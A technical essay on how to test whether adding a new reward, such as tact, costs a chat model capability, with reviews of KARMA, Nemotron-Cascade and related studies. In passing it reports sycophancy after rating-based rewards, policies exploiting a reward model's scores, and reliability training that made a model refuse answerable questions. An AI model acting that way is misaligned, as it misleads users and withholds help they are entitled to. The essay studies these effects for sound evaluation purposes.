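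Here $F$ and $BT$ are the raw rates, without the guessing correction. The standard error in the example is 0.74 points, so the 90% interval (the estimate ± 1.645 standard errors) runs from about −2.2 to +0.2 points.

Kübler and colleagues use an even simpler test, a one-sided version of McNemar's test. It ignores every question on which the two versions agree. If training did no net harm, each of the 220 changed answers was as likely to be a gain as a loss. The chance of at least 120 losses would then be about 10%, which is too high to rule out luck.

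A larger test would give a clearer answer. If the rates of loss and gain stayed the same on the full MMLU test of 14,042 questions, the interval would run from about −1.5 to −0.5 points, and the coin-toss probability would drop to about 1 in 5,000.

The test depends on the imbalance between losses and gains, so many changed answers alone don't show harm. Kübler and colleagues compared two ways of running a Llama model at lower numerical precision on 25,282 questions. One changed 9.0% of the answers and lowered accuracy by 0.79 points, a result that would occur by chance about twice in 100,000 tries. The other changed 8.7% of the answers but left accuracy unchanged.

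Kübler and colleagues conclude that developers should look at the imbalance between gains and losses, while Harmon and colleagues want the losses counted separately. Which is better depends on what the 2,000 questions represent. Gains offset losses if the questions are a sample of chemistry in general, but not if they are the particular facts that the company's customers look up.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that intervals based on the bell curve, like those above, understate the uncertainty when a test has fewer than a few hundred questions. The coin-toss probability is exact for a test of any size, so it is safer for one as short as GPQA Diamond.

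### Why "no significant difference" is not "no loss"

With 2,000 questions, the company could truthfully report no statistically significant loss. It would be wrong to conclude that there was no loss, because the interval includes a two-point loss as well as zero.

If the true loss is one point and 11% of the answers change, the test on 2,000 questions detects the loss only 38% of the time, and a test on 200 questions detects it 11% of the time. A developer who treats "not significant" as "unharmed" is therefore more likely to report no harm after testing fewer questions.

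Most comparisons in Singh's collection were inconclusive. Among 1,398 comparisons from an older public leaderboard, 69% showed neither a detectable difference nor equality to within two points, as did 78% of 309 newer ones. Singh also examined 16 published claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original. None came with a threshold, stated in advance, for how large a difference would count as negligible.

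In an equivalence test, the company first decides on a margin $m$, the largest change it would consider unimportant. It may claim equivalence only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the change lies between $-m$ and $+m$. This amounts to two tests at the 5% level, one ruling out a loss larger than $m$ and the other a gain larger than $m$. A company worried only about harm can use just the first test, which requires the lower end of the interval to be above $-m$.

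With a margin of two points, the company's result on 2,000 questions fails, because the interval reaches −2.2. The result on 14,042 questions shows a real loss but still passes, because the loss is smaller than two points. *NOLLI* (2026) reports a similar outcome for puzzles in Korean and English. Four models' scores differed detectably between the two languages, but by no more than 4.8 points, within a margin of 10. A 10-point margin would be far too wide to support a claim that training a model to be tactful doesn't harm its performance in chemistry.

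The company must choose the margin before it sees the results. Otherwise it could look at the interval, pick 2.5 points and claim equivalence. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) explains that a margin taken from the data still bounds how large the effect could be but doesn't establish equivalence. The company could report that its results on 2,000 questions rule out a loss of more than 2.2 points and let readers judge whether that is small.

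To have an 80% chance of ruling out a loss of $m$ when the true loss is $\delta$, the company needs about

$$N = (F + BT)\left(\frac{1.645 + 0.842}{m - \delta}\right)^2$$

questions, with $m$ and $\delta$ as proportions. If 11% of the answers change, a two-point margin takes about 1,700 questions when there is no true loss, and about 6,800 when the true loss is one point.

Singh uses this formula with $\delta = 0$ and the rates at which compression typically changes answers. At a two-point margin, MMLU requires 2,164 questions and GPQA 749, far more than the 198 in GPQA Diamond. GPQA is the harder test, but fewer of its answers changed, and the number of changes is what counts. Tact training may well change more answers than compression does, so the company should measure its own rate. (Singh presents these counts as giving an 80% chance of passing the two-sided test. They do so for the one-sided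 version. An unchanged model would pass the two-sided test only about 60% of the time, and raising that to 80% takes about 39% more questions.)

### Repeated answers and repeated training runs

The result of the comparison varies by chance with the choice of questions, the random sampling of answers, and the training run, and each source of variation has to be addressed separately.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability $p$ each time. The chance that it is right on the first attempt and wrong on the second is $p(1-p)$. If $p = 0.5$ for each of 400 questions, an unchanged model tested twice would appear to lose about 100 correct answers and gain about 100. To reduce this noise, the company can sample, say, ten responses per question before and after training and compare the shares that are correct. A drop from nine correct responses to six then counts as a loss of 0.3.

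Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models and found that in paired comparisons, randomness in the answers usually contributes more noise than the choice of questions. Repeated sampling is therefore well worth the extra compute. For a model that solves half of HumanEval's 164 problems, an unpaired comparison needs a difference of about 11 points to reach significance at the 5% level. Pairing alone lowers this to 8 points, and pairing combined with averaging over repeated answers lowers it to between 2 and 4.

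Ten responses to each of 2,000 questions are not 20,000 independent results. Treating them as independent makes the standard error too small, so *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, groups the responses by question. The same applies to paraphrases of one question or questions about one passage. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

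Anthropic's summary of Miller's paper suggests another way to remove sampling noise, which is to score each multiple-choice question by the probability the model gives to the correct letter. This works when the model answers without reasoning first. But a chat model's letter probabilities can be a poor match for the answers it writes.

More questions and more samples don't reduce the randomness of training. Cho and colleagues trained a model twice with the same settings but different random seeds, and at one learning rate the gains on the new task differed by at least 10 points. Singh compared two compression methods, each run with five random draws of sample text. In five of eight comparisons, which method did better depended on the draw.

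To decide whether to release one particular model, the company needs to know only whether that model got worse, which it can find out with the paired test on one run. But to claim that tact rewards are harmless in general, it has to treat each run as a single observation. Suppose three runs lose 0.2, 1.0 and 1.8 points against their controls. The average loss is one point, but the 90% interval for the change in score is −2.3 to +0.3, even if the test has unlimited questions. Wang notes that repeated runs on the same questions don't show how the result would vary with other questions, so they can't replace a large test.

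Even a loss that appears in every run can have a trivial cause. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of reasoning in Greek, all 12 fine-tuned models scored about 3 points lower on common sense because of how the test elicited their answers, not because they had forgotten anything.

### Many tests at once

A company that runs 20 separate tests at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm when nothing has changed. Holm's correction, which *evalci* includes, is a common remedy. It sorts the results by $p$-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme if nothing had changed. The smallest must be below 0.05/20, the next below 0.05/19, and so on until one fails. The correction must cover every test the company ran, including any it does not report.

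If the question is only whether the model got worse somewhere, Kübler and colleagues offer three ways to combine the tests:

- Pool all the questions and apply the coin-toss test once. This works best when the damage is spread across many skills.
- Take the test with the largest drop relative to its noise, and use simulation to find how often chance alone would produce a largest drop of that size. This works best when one skill has collapsed.
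- Use Fisher's method, which adds up the logarithms of the separate $p$-values. It is a compromise between the other two.

The second suits the tact proposal, since training can ruin one unexpected skill and leave the rest alone. Kübler and colleagues flag harm if any of the three $p$-values is below 0.05, which can raise the false alarm rate to as much as 15%. Their most striking result, a drop of only 0.3 points in a 70-billion-parameter model, counts as significant only under this rule. Its smallest $p$-value was 0.025, and multiplying by three to correct for the three tests gives 0.075, which is above the threshold.

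To claim that no skill fell by more than the margin, the company needs the model to pass every equivalence test. Each test can use the ordinary 5% level because one failure is enough to defeat the claim. But if an undamaged model has an 80% chance of passing each of 12 independent tests, it will pass all of them only 7% of the time. The company should therefore plan for many more questions per test, or limit the claim to the few skills that matter most.

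### Drift in next-word predictions

All these measures need questions with known answers. Measuring KL divergence doesn't, and neither does a similar measure that Kalajdzievski proposed in 2024. The original model reads a text and predicts each next token, and the measure is how improbable the new model finds those predictions:

$$\mathcal{L}_f = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_{\text{new}}\big(\hat y_t \mid x_{<t}\big),$$

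where $\hat y_t$ is the original model's prediction at position $t$, $x_{<t}$ is the text up to that point, and $T$ is the number of positions. If the original model gave its prediction a probability of 0.8 and the new model gives it 0.6, the value rises from 0.22 to 0.51. It doesn't start at zero, because the original model isn't certain of its own predictions, so the company should subtract the starting value.

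Unlike test scores, the measure can reveal change in a model that scored poorly to begin with, and improvements on some questions can't cancel losses on others. It also responds to small shifts in probability before any answer changes. Kalajdzievski measured drift on Wikipedia articles after fine-tuning the Llama 2 chat model on either instructions or recent news. Drift rose almost linearly as the model got better at predicting the new data, and for a given amount of learning, neither stopping early nor training fewer weights reduced it. That study used supervised fine-tuning, so the relationship may differ for reinforcement learning.

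As with KL divergence, a rise in drift doesn't by itself show harm, because drift increases whether the new model has forgotten something or corrected one of the original's mistakes. The measure also covers only the texts on which the company computes it. Since it takes little compute, the company could run it at every checkpoint on chemistry textbooks and transcripts of real conversations, then run the full set of questions wherever drift rises sharply.

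## A worked case: a one-billion-parameter reward model trained on Reddit votes

Two papers by Jared Scott and Jesse Roberts describe a plan much like the company's, but with popularity on Reddit as the target instead of tact. Scott and Roberts trained a small reward model on Reddit votes and used it to fine-tune language models. The first paper, *Reward-Guided Fine-Tuning of Language Models with Social Feedback* (2026), reported better humour and engagement with "comparable reasoning ability". The abstract gives no figures, so "comparable" could mean a loss of half a point or of three. The second, *KARMA*, gives every model's scores before and after training, so readers can check the claim about reasoning.

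### What they trained

Reddit users vote comments up or down, and a comment's net votes are its karma. Scott and Roberts trained a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on 400,000 comments to predict how users had voted, given the conversation so far. They removed community names and put the conversations in a chat-like format so that the model would learn about the replies rather than the communities. The model's accuracy was 70.8%.

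The researchers then used PPO to train six language models against this reward model. These were two Falcon models, one Llama model, and three models from Pythia, a family made for research. They trained each model once on ordinary chats and once on Reddit conversations, with the same reward model both times.

The KL coefficient was 0.5, which is 25 times the value OpenAI used for InstructGPT. The two values are comparable only if the rewards have similar scales, but a penalty this strong may be one reason both the gains and the losses were small.

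### The fall in MMLU scores

The table shows the percentage of MMLU questions each model answered correctly, and whether its score on TruthfulQA got better or worse.

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after chats | MMLU after Reddit | TruthfulQA after chats | TruthfulQA after Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-1B | 39.3 | 39.1 | 36.9 | Worse | Worse |
| Falcon-7B | 65.3 | 64.3 | 62.3 | Worse | Worse |
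| Llama-8B | 54.1 | 53.7 | 53.2 | Worse | Worse |
| Pythia-70M | 19.8 | 19.2 | 19.5 | Worse | Better |
| Pythia-1B | 23.3 | 22.9 | 22.9 | Worse | Better |
| Pythia-6.9B | 24.8 | 24.1 | 24.3 | Worse | Better |

MMLU scores fell in all 12 comparisons, by between 0.2 and 3.0 points, a decrease Scott and Roberts call minor. If training made no difference, a starting model would outscore both of its trained versions about a third of the time, and all six would do so with a probability of about 1 in 729. So the training almost certainly lowered MMLU scores.

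Falcon-7B lost one point, or about 140 answers, after training on ordinary chats. If we treat the two scores as coming from separate exams, the fall is 1.8 standard errors, just short of significance at the 5% level.

A paired test would be better, but it requires the number of answers that switched between right and wrong, which Scott and Roberts don't report. The fall is 2.7 standard errors if 20% of the answers switched, and 5.3 if 5% did.

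The fall is significant unless more than about 37% of the answers switched, which would be unusually high. Singh found that a median of 7% of answers switched in compressed models whose scores hadn't changed. The maximum was 34%, for an old 7-billion-parameter model on one MMLU subject with 198 questions. Reward training may well change more answers than compression does, but two versions of Falcon-7B with nothing in common except their scores would differ on only about 46%. Miller expects even unrelated models to often get the same questions wrong, so the true figure should be well below 46%.

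The fall is therefore probably real but small. Even the wider, unpaired 90% interval runs from a loss of 0.1 points to 1.9 points, so Falcon-7B would pass an equivalence test with a margin of two points.

After training on Reddit conversations, it would fail. The interval then runs from a loss of 3.9 points to a loss of 2.1, which is entirely outside the margin. Falcon-1B lost 2.4 points, more than four standard errors without any pairing. Scott and Roberts describe the differences between the two kinds of training as generally not statistically meaningful. This is fair for the other four models, but the Falcon models scored 2.2 and 2.0 points lower after Reddit than after ordinary chats, and both differences are more than three standard errors. (All these intervals allow for the choice of questions but not for chance differences between training runs.)

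### Three models with no score to lose

All three Pythia models started at or below 25%, the score expected from guessing. In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) found similar scores, between 24.9% and 26.0%, for GPT-3 models with up to 13 billion parameters. Half of *KARMA*'s 12 comparisons come from models already at chance, so they are not evidence that knowledge survived.

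The Pythia models were already guessing, but their scores still fell by 0.6 points on average after training on ordinary chats. The scores of the two Falcon models and Llama-8B, which did have knowledge to lose, fell by 0.5 points on average after the same training. Since the guessing models lost just as much, I don't think one can confidently call that 0.5-point drop forgetting. After Reddit training, the average fall was 0.4 points for the Pythia models and 2.1 for the others. The 2.1-point drop looks more like a loss of ability.

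Something other than knowledge must have lowered the Pythia scores, and the answer format is an obvious candidate. Pythia-70M's starting score of 19.8% is about 14 standard errors below chance, so uniform random guessing can't explain it. The model would score about that if it guessed at random and the scoring program couldn't read a fifth of its answers. A strong preference for one letter could also pull the score below 25%. If training made the answers slightly harder for the program to read, every model's score could fall without any loss of knowledge.

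The Llama-8B score has a similar problem. Scott and Roberts measured 54.1% before training. The Technology Innovation Institute's *Falcon3-7B-Base* (2024), the documentation page for one of its own models, lists 65.2% for Llama 3.1 8B with five worked examples in the prompt. Scott and Roberts may have used another Llama version or a different prompt. If their set-up understated Llama-8B's knowledge before training, it could also have missed some of the loss afterwards. The Falcon result is closer to what one would expect, since the institute lists 67.5% for Falcon3-7B-Base, probably the model that *KARMA* calls Falcon-7B.

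Llama-8B is also an awkward case because the reward model is a Llama too. Scott and Roberts suspect that a policy from the same family can exploit the reward model's scores more easily, so they left Llama-1B out of the experiment. Of the models tested, only the two Falcon models have MMLU scores above chance and no family connection to the reward model.

### Truthfulness

*KARMA* found a more consistent drop on TruthfulQA, at least after ordinary chats. TruthfulQA (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) has 817 questions about popular misconceptions, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. A model's score is either the percentage of its answers that a person judged true or the share of probability it gave to true reference answers, from 0 to 1.

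The scores in *KARMA* are all negative, between about −5 and −38, and Scott and Roberts don't explain the scale. *No One Size Fits All* (2026) describes one way of scoring TruthfulQA that can produce negative numbers. It measures how similar the model's answer is to each reference answer, then subtracts the highest similarity to a false answer from the highest similarity to a true one. Scott and Roberts may have used this method or another, such as logarithms of probabilities. Without knowing the scale, readers can tell which way a score moved but not whether the change was large.

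There is some reason to trust the direction. Before training, the larger Pythia models scored worse than the smaller ones, and Lin and colleagues found the same pattern in the model families they tested.

After training on ordinary chats, all six models became less factual, which would happen by chance one time in 64 if each model were equally likely to improve or get worse. After training on Reddit, the Falcon models and Llama-8B became less factual, but all three Pythia models improved. Factuality therefore fell in nine of the 12 comparisons, although the abstract describes it as "consistently diminished by KARMA across all conditions".

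The Pythia models may have improved simply by saying less, depending on how Scott and Roberts scored the test. Lin and colleagues count an answer as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a model that answered "No comment" to every question would get a perfect score for truthfulness.

Two other results fit this explanation. After Reddit training, toxicity fell in these three models and rose in the other three. This fits because a model that writes very little seldom writes anything toxic. Pythia-70M and Pythia-1B finished with TruthfulQA scores only 0.001 apart, although their starting scores were far apart and one model is 14 times the size of the other. Perhaps both were giving the same few empty responses, which anyone with the trained models could check by reading some of their answers.

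### Whether the reward itself disfavours accuracy

Scott and Roberts considered whether PPO had made the models forget facts. They reasoned that forgetting should also have lowered MMLU scores, which barely changed. Reddit text couldn't be the cause either, since truthfulness also fell in models trained only on ordinary chats. They concluded that the reward itself reduces accuracy, because comments that please people on Reddit often aren't strictly true.

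This is plausible, and it would mean that training makes wrong answers more probable without erasing the right ones, as seems to have happened in the warmth experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues.

But the MMLU argument holds only for the three models that could have shown a loss there. The Pythia results after Reddit training also fit the argument poorly, because truthfulness rose with the same reward model. If those models had collapsed, their scores are weak evidence about the reward either way.

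The bigger gap is the lack of a control run with the same prompts but shuffled rewards. Training a raw language model on chats could make it less truthful whatever the reward. A model that used to ramble may start giving direct answers, and some of those will be popular misconceptions. Lin and colleagues found a similar pattern across model sizes, with larger models giving more informative answers but also more false ones.

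One could test the explanation without training anything, by using the Reddit reward model to score the true and false reference answers that TruthfulQA provides for every question. If the false answers score higher, Scott and Roberts are probably right. If the scores are about the same, the cause is more likely to be elsewhere in the training. Answers sampled from the policies would make a better test.

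The sycophancy results rule out the simple explanation that Reddit votes teach a model to agree with the user. In Falcon-7B, the sycophancy score fell from 0.470 to 0.355 after ordinary chats and to 0.210 after Reddit, and Falcon-1B changed in much the same way. Llama-8B rose slightly after chats and by about a tenth after Reddit. The Pythia scores stayed close to zero throughout. So the Falcon models became both less truthful and less sycophantic, whereas GPT-4o became more sycophantic after OpenAI added a reward based on users' ratings. Reddit users often upvote replies that contradict someone, which may explain the difference.

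An outside experiment suggests that the effect of popularity on accuracy varies by model. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write social media posts about news articles. GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of 20 people who chose between pairs of posts. El and Zou then fine-tuned each model on the posts the audience preferred. In a second version, the model also learned to predict what the audience thought of each post. GPT-4o then checked new posts for disinformation, such as an inflated number of deaths.

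| Model | Before training | Trained on preferred posts | Also trained on audience's thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |

Disinformation nearly tripled in Qwen and fell by more than a quarter in Llama, although the audience was the same. The abstract mentions only the rise in Qwen. Both models ended at around 5%. The audience may have favoured a style of post that came with a certain rate of error, and training may have moved both models towards that style, but this is a guess from only two models. When El and Zou trained the models to write election messages instead, disinformation rose in both.

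The result counts against any general rule that rewarding popularity makes a model less accurate, although the audience was simulated and the training wasn't reinforcement learning against a reward model. The company would have to test its own reward and model.

### The gain in humour, and the models it started from

Whether a small loss is acceptable also depends on what the training achieved. *KARMA* presents humour as one of its clearest improvements. On the humour test, Falcon-1B rose from 49.8% to 51.4% after training on ordinary chats, and Pythia-1B from 50.0% to 50.1%.

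The test comes from *ColBERT* (Annamoradnejad and Zoghi, 2020), which collected 100,000 jokes and 100,000 news headlines. The task is to tell the jokes from the headlines, and random guessing scores 50%. Both models scored at chance before the training and very close to it afterwards. The task isn't especially hard for a model trained on examples of it. The paper's own classifier, with 110 million parameters, got 98.2% right, and a simple statistical method based on word counts got 87.6%.

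Falcon-1B's gain of 1.6 points may not be due to chance. It would be highly statistically significant on the 40,000 examples that Annamoradnejad and Zoghi set aside for testing, but not significant on a sample of 1,000. Even if the gain is real, a model trained on Reddit votes might learn to recognise Reddit's style without learning much about humour, because the jokes also came from Reddit. A company adding humour to a chat model would want it to make jokes, which is a different skill from recognising them.

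Scott and Roberts also describe their starting models as unaligned, so *KARMA* didn't test the company's question, which is whether adding another reward harms a model that has already been preference-tuned. Such a model already writes politely, so the new reward may have less to change. But the harm could also be greater, because Padmanabhan and colleagues found that further training did the most damage to skills learned in post-training. Scott and Roberts say they didn't test calibration or consistency over long responses, either of which tact training might affect.

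### A more accurate reward model that trained worse behaviour

The most useful result in *KARMA* for anyone building a small reward model comes from a second version of the reward model, which also took as input a comment's community and the time it was posted. This version predicted votes better, and its accuracy and two related measures each rose by about 3 to 4%. Scott and Roberts then used it to train Falcon-1B and Pythia-1B.

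| Model and measure | Before training | Original reward model | More accurate reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-1B, humour (higher is better) | 0.498 | 0.514 | 0.491 |
| Falcon-1B, toxicity (lower is better) | 0.058 | 0.041 | 0.100 |
| Falcon-1B, sycophancy (lower is better) | 0.482 | 0.383 | 0.593 |
| Pythia-1B, humour (higher is better) | 0.500 | 0.501 | 0.499 |
| Pythia-1B, toxicity (lower is better) | 0.071 | 0.053 | −0.018 |
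| Pythia-1B, sycophancy (lower is better) | −0.002 | −0.012 | −0.015 |

For Falcon-1B, the original reward model improved all three measures, and the more accurate one made all three worse than before training. Both reward models improved a fourth measure, social bias, by similar amounts. The Pythia-1B results don't show the same harm. Its toxicity was lowest with the more accurate reward model, but the reported score was −0.018, and toxicity scores are normally probabilities, which can't be negative. The evidence of harm therefore comes mainly from one model with 1 billion parameters.

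Scott and Roberts explain it as shortcut learning, where a model predicts well from clues that have little to do with what its makers wanted it to learn. A comment posted in a busy community at a busy hour gets more votes regardless of its content. A reward model that is given the community and the time can therefore predict votes while relying less on the reply itself.

This explanation is more convincing given how reward training works. Suppose the company's chat model writes eight responses to one message. The community and the time, if any, are the same for all eight. Knowing them helps predict how many votes a typical reply would get, but it can't help rank the eight responses, and training depends on that ranking. The extra accuracy came from comparing comments in different conversations.

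A company could easily make the same mistake when measuring tact. If it trained a reward model on customers' ratings and included the subject of each conversation in the input, the model might learn that customers give low ratings after conversations about refunds. It would then predict ratings better without measuring tact any better. The company can avoid this mistake by measuring accuracy only on pairs of responses to the same message.

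## Results from other training runs

Scott and Roberts started from models without preference tuning and ran no control with a different reward. Four other studies each include part of what theirs lacked, but none matches the tact proposal exactly.

### A reward for admitting ignorance

The closest match is *Rejection Improves Reliability* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), which used Llama 2-chat 7B, a now-old model that Meta had already preference-tuned. The researchers wanted to add one quality, a readiness to say "I don't know" instead of giving a wrong answer.

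The researchers built the comparisons for their reward model automatically. For each arithmetic problem, they sampled several answers from the chat model and checked them. If every answer was right, they marked a correct answer as better than a refusal. If every answer was wrong, they marked a refusal as better than a wrong answer. If the results were mixed, they marked a correct answer as better than a wrong one. For the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, they used no answer key and preferred an answer to a refusal only when more than half of the samples agreed. They trained the reward model on general helpfulness comparisons first, then on these comparisons. They then trained the chat model against it using PPO with a KL penalty.

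The trained model scored 46.2% on MMLU, with five worked examples in the prompt. Xu and colleagues report no significant loss in any of the test's four subject groups, which they attribute to the short training run. They don't say how large a loss would have counted as significant. Still, this is fairly direct evidence that a finished chat model can be trained with an extra learned reward and keep most of its knowledge.

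Performance is harder to judge. The table lists refusals and wrong answers separately, as percentages of GSM8K questions. The cautious system prompt was a standing instruction, placed before the conversation, not to give false information.

| Version of Llama 2-chat 7B | Correct | Refused | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no system prompt | 24.6 | 1.6 | 73.8 |
| Original, cautious system prompt | 10.4 | 53.9 | 35.7 |
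| Trained with a helpfulness reward model | 17.4 | 25.5 | 57.1 |
| Trained with the reliability reward model | 17.0 | 42.6 | 40.4 |

The model trained for reliability was 7.6 points less accurate than the original model without a system prompt and 6.6 points more accurate than the original model under the cautious prompt. The fairest comparison is with the helpfulness run, which used the same training prompts and a reward model not trained on the reliability comparisons. The reliability run was only 0.4 points less accurate than that control, a difference well within chance, and its rate of wrong answers was 16.7 points lower. Most of the 7.6-point loss therefore can't be due to the reliability reward itself.

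The model could probably still give many of the missing correct answers. It refused 42.6% of the questions. If its mathematical ability was unchanged, these refusals account for the whole loss, which implies that the original model would have got about 18% of the refused questions right.

Mistakes by the reward model are one likely reason for the unnecessary refusals. On GSM8K questions that the chat model reliably got right, the helpfulness reward model scored the correct answer above a refusal 95.0% of the time. After training on the reliability comparisons, it did so only 70.6% of the time. On arithmetic, where Xu and colleagues had checked the answers used to build the comparisons, the figure rose from 73.9% to 88.4%. A company could measure this error before training a model to be cautious, by comparing the reward model's scores for refusals and correct answers on questions the model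 already gets right.

An accurate reward didn't prevent the problem when the prompts were too narrow. In another run, Xu and colleagues used only arithmetic prompts and replaced the reward model with a program that gave 1 for a right answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. The model got 8.6% of the GSM8K questions right and refused 51.0%. Supervised fine-tuning on arithmetic produced a model that refused almost every GSM8K question.

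The researchers also tried leaving the chat model unchanged, sampling five answers to each question and refusing when the answers disagreed. This method got 20.1% of the GSM8K questions right and 22.9% wrong, both better than reliability training, but they estimated that it took ten times as much computation as a single answer.

The study did not test whether a small reward model would be enough. Its reward model was another copy of Llama 2-chat 7B, the same size as the model it trained.

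### A large reward model with no KL penalty

In *Nemotron-Cascade* (December 2025), Wang, Lee and colleagues used a much larger reward model, with 72 billion parameters, to train policies of 8 and 14 billion. Preference training lasted about 800 steps, with no KL penalty. They then trained the models with four further rewards in turn, first for following precise instructions, then for mathematics, competitive programming and software repair. They tested the models after every stage, so readers can follow each skill through the whole sequence.

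The table shows the scores of the 8-billion-parameter model that always reasons before it answers. Each column gives the scores after that stage.

| Test | Supervised fine-tuning | Preferences | Instructions | Mathematics | Programming | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 83.6 | 83.9 | 83.8 | 83.8 | 84.3 | 84.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | 74.5 | 76.2 | 74.8 | 75.0 | 75.4 | 75.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | 64.2 | 67.3 | 65.2 | 63.8 | 67.7 | 66.7 |
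| ArenaHard | 71.7 | 89.9 | 86.3 | 84.0 | 85.4 | 85.8 |
| IFEval | 66.3 | 45.5 | 83.3 | 84.7 | 83.1 | 83.7 |
| AIME25 | 71.6 | 75.1 | 72.3 | 80.2 | 81.8 | 81.4 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 56.7 | 67.3 | 65.9 | 68.1 | 71.0 | 71.4 |

Preference training did not visibly damage knowledge. MMLU rose slightly and GPQA Diamond rose by about three points. The GPQA gain would be weak evidence on its own, since the score also moved by 3.9 points between the mathematics and programming stages. But the report's other two models, a 14-billion-parameter model and an 8-billion-parameter model that can answer with or without reasoning, also gained about three points.

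The programming score rose by more than ten points, although the preference training contained no programming prompts. Wang, Lee and colleagues explain that the reward made the model less wordy and repetitive, so it used its limited reasoning space better. But the model had only been through supervised fine-tuning before this stage, so a company with a preference-tuned model can't expect the same gain.

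IFEval scores fell by 20.8 points in the same stage, and by 20.7 and 13.6 points in the other two models. Wang, Lee and colleagues attribute the drop to the reward model, which favoured qualities that people like even when these conflicted with an explicit constraint. For example, a reader may prefer a fuller answer to one that keeps to a 50-word limit. They also note that the training prompts resembled the IFEval prompts, which fits their view that the risk of forgetting is greatest when two rewards conflict on similar prompts.

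The researchers left mathematics and competitive programming out of this preference training because they trusted the reward model less on those subjects. The 2-point loss on AIME25 came from an early run that included mathematics.

### A new reward after preference training

The instruction-following stage is closer to the company's plan than the preference stage, because it adds a new reward to a model that has already been through preference training. The new reward came from a program that checks constraints, so the stage doesn't test a learned scorer of a new quality. In the two models that always reason, the researchers used their gate to combine the program's reward with the preference reward. The table shows how the scores changed in all three models.

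| Test | 8B, always reasons | 8B, reasoning optional | 14B, always reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | +37.8 | +40.3 | +25.1 |
| MMLU | −0.1 | +0.3 | −0.2 |
| MMLU-Pro | −1.4 | −3.3 | −1.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | −2.1 | −0.7 | −1.2 |
| ArenaHard | −3.6 | −2.1 | −2.9 |
| AIME25 | −2.8 | +0.2 | +0.5 |

The new reward raised instruction-following above its level before the damage. The model could have relearned the ability during the roughly 800 steps of direct training, so this doesn't show that the ability had only been hidden.

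MMLU scores hardly changed, but scores on the harder MMLU-Pro fell in all three models. MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 questions, so each drop is more than two standard errors even without pairing the answers. The drops may reflect shorter reasoning rather than lost knowledge, because instruction training also shortened the models' reasoning, and longer reasoning helps more on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU.

Wang, Lee and colleagues write that later stages fully recovered most of these losses, apart from ArenaHard. This is true of mathematics and programming, but in all three models MMLU-Pro never returned to the level it had after preference training, finishing 0.7, 2.1 and 0.7 points below. The report's main table shows a 1.3-point gain for the model with optional reasoning because it compares the finished model with the one before any reinforcement learning. The same model lost 2.1 points relative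 to the preference-tuned checkpoint, which is the company's starting point.

For the model with optional reasoning, the researchers trained instruction-following only on responses written without reasoning. Its mathematics scores, measured with reasoning switched on, barely changed, and its instruction-following still improved when it reasoned. This would be an easy safeguard for the company to try, since tact concerns the final reply. But it is incomplete, because this model also had the largest fall on MMLU-Pro. The larger fall may be due to longer training, since this model trained for about 3,000 steps and the others for about 800.

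The order of the rewards also mattered. Results were much worse when instruction training came before preference training. A reward for tact added last could likewise undo a stricter skill taught in an earlier stage. None of these comparisons has a control run without the new reward.

### Turning the strength up and down

If a new reward does cost some ability, the company will want to know how the loss grows as the new behaviour gets stronger. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, built a control for this that works after training. It mixes the tuned model $\pi_1$ with the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$:

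$$\pi_\lambda(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\left[\frac{\pi_1(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]^{\lambda}.$$

If the tuned model is the exact optimum for a reward $r$ with KL coefficient $\beta$, the bracket is proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$. Raising it to the power $\lambda$ gives $e^{\lambda r/\beta}$, the same result as training with a coefficient of $\beta/\lambda$. So $\lambda = 0$ gives the starting model, $\lambda = 1$ gives the tuned model, and $\lambda = 2$ gives the model that training with half the KL coefficient would have produced. In the three-answer example with $\beta = 1$, the probability of the correct answer is 0.60 at $\lambda = 0$, 0.40 at $\lambda = 1$ and 0.21 at $\lambda = 2$.

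No system can compute this for every possible response, so Zhu and colleagues approximate it one token at a time. They combine the logits, the raw scores each model gives to possible next tokens, as $\lambda h_1 + (1-\lambda)h_{\mathrm{ref}}$. If the tuned model gives a token a logit of 3 and the starting model gives it 2, a strength of $\lambda = 2$ produces a logit of 4.

Running two models takes about twice the time and memory. The researchers therefore trained only a copy of the network's bottom layer, placed in front of the original layers. They initialized the copy to pass its input through unchanged. The system runs text through the network with and without the extra layer and combines the two sets of logits.

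The tests applied direct preference optimization, with no separate reward model, to chat models that had already been through supervised fine-tuning. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B. MT-Bench rates a model's answers out of 10 in two-turn conversations.

| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | ArenaHard win rate | MT-Bench, first turn | MT-Bench, second turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength 0 | 8.3% | 7.43 | 7.01 |
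| Strength 0.5 | 30.5% | 8.17 | 7.53 |
| Strength 1 | 45.1% | 8.21 | 6.70 |
| Strength 1.5 | 50.8% | 8.48 | 5.94 |
| Strength 2 | 50.3% | 8.51 | 5.58 |
| All weights trained, strength 1 | 45.5% | 8.21 | 7.80 |
| All weights trained, strength 2 | 58.0% | 8.59 | 8.28 |

With the extra layer, stronger tuning kept improving the model's first answers while its answers to follow-up questions got much worse. Zhu and colleagues call this an alignment tax and attribute it to the preference data, which contained only single-turn conversations.

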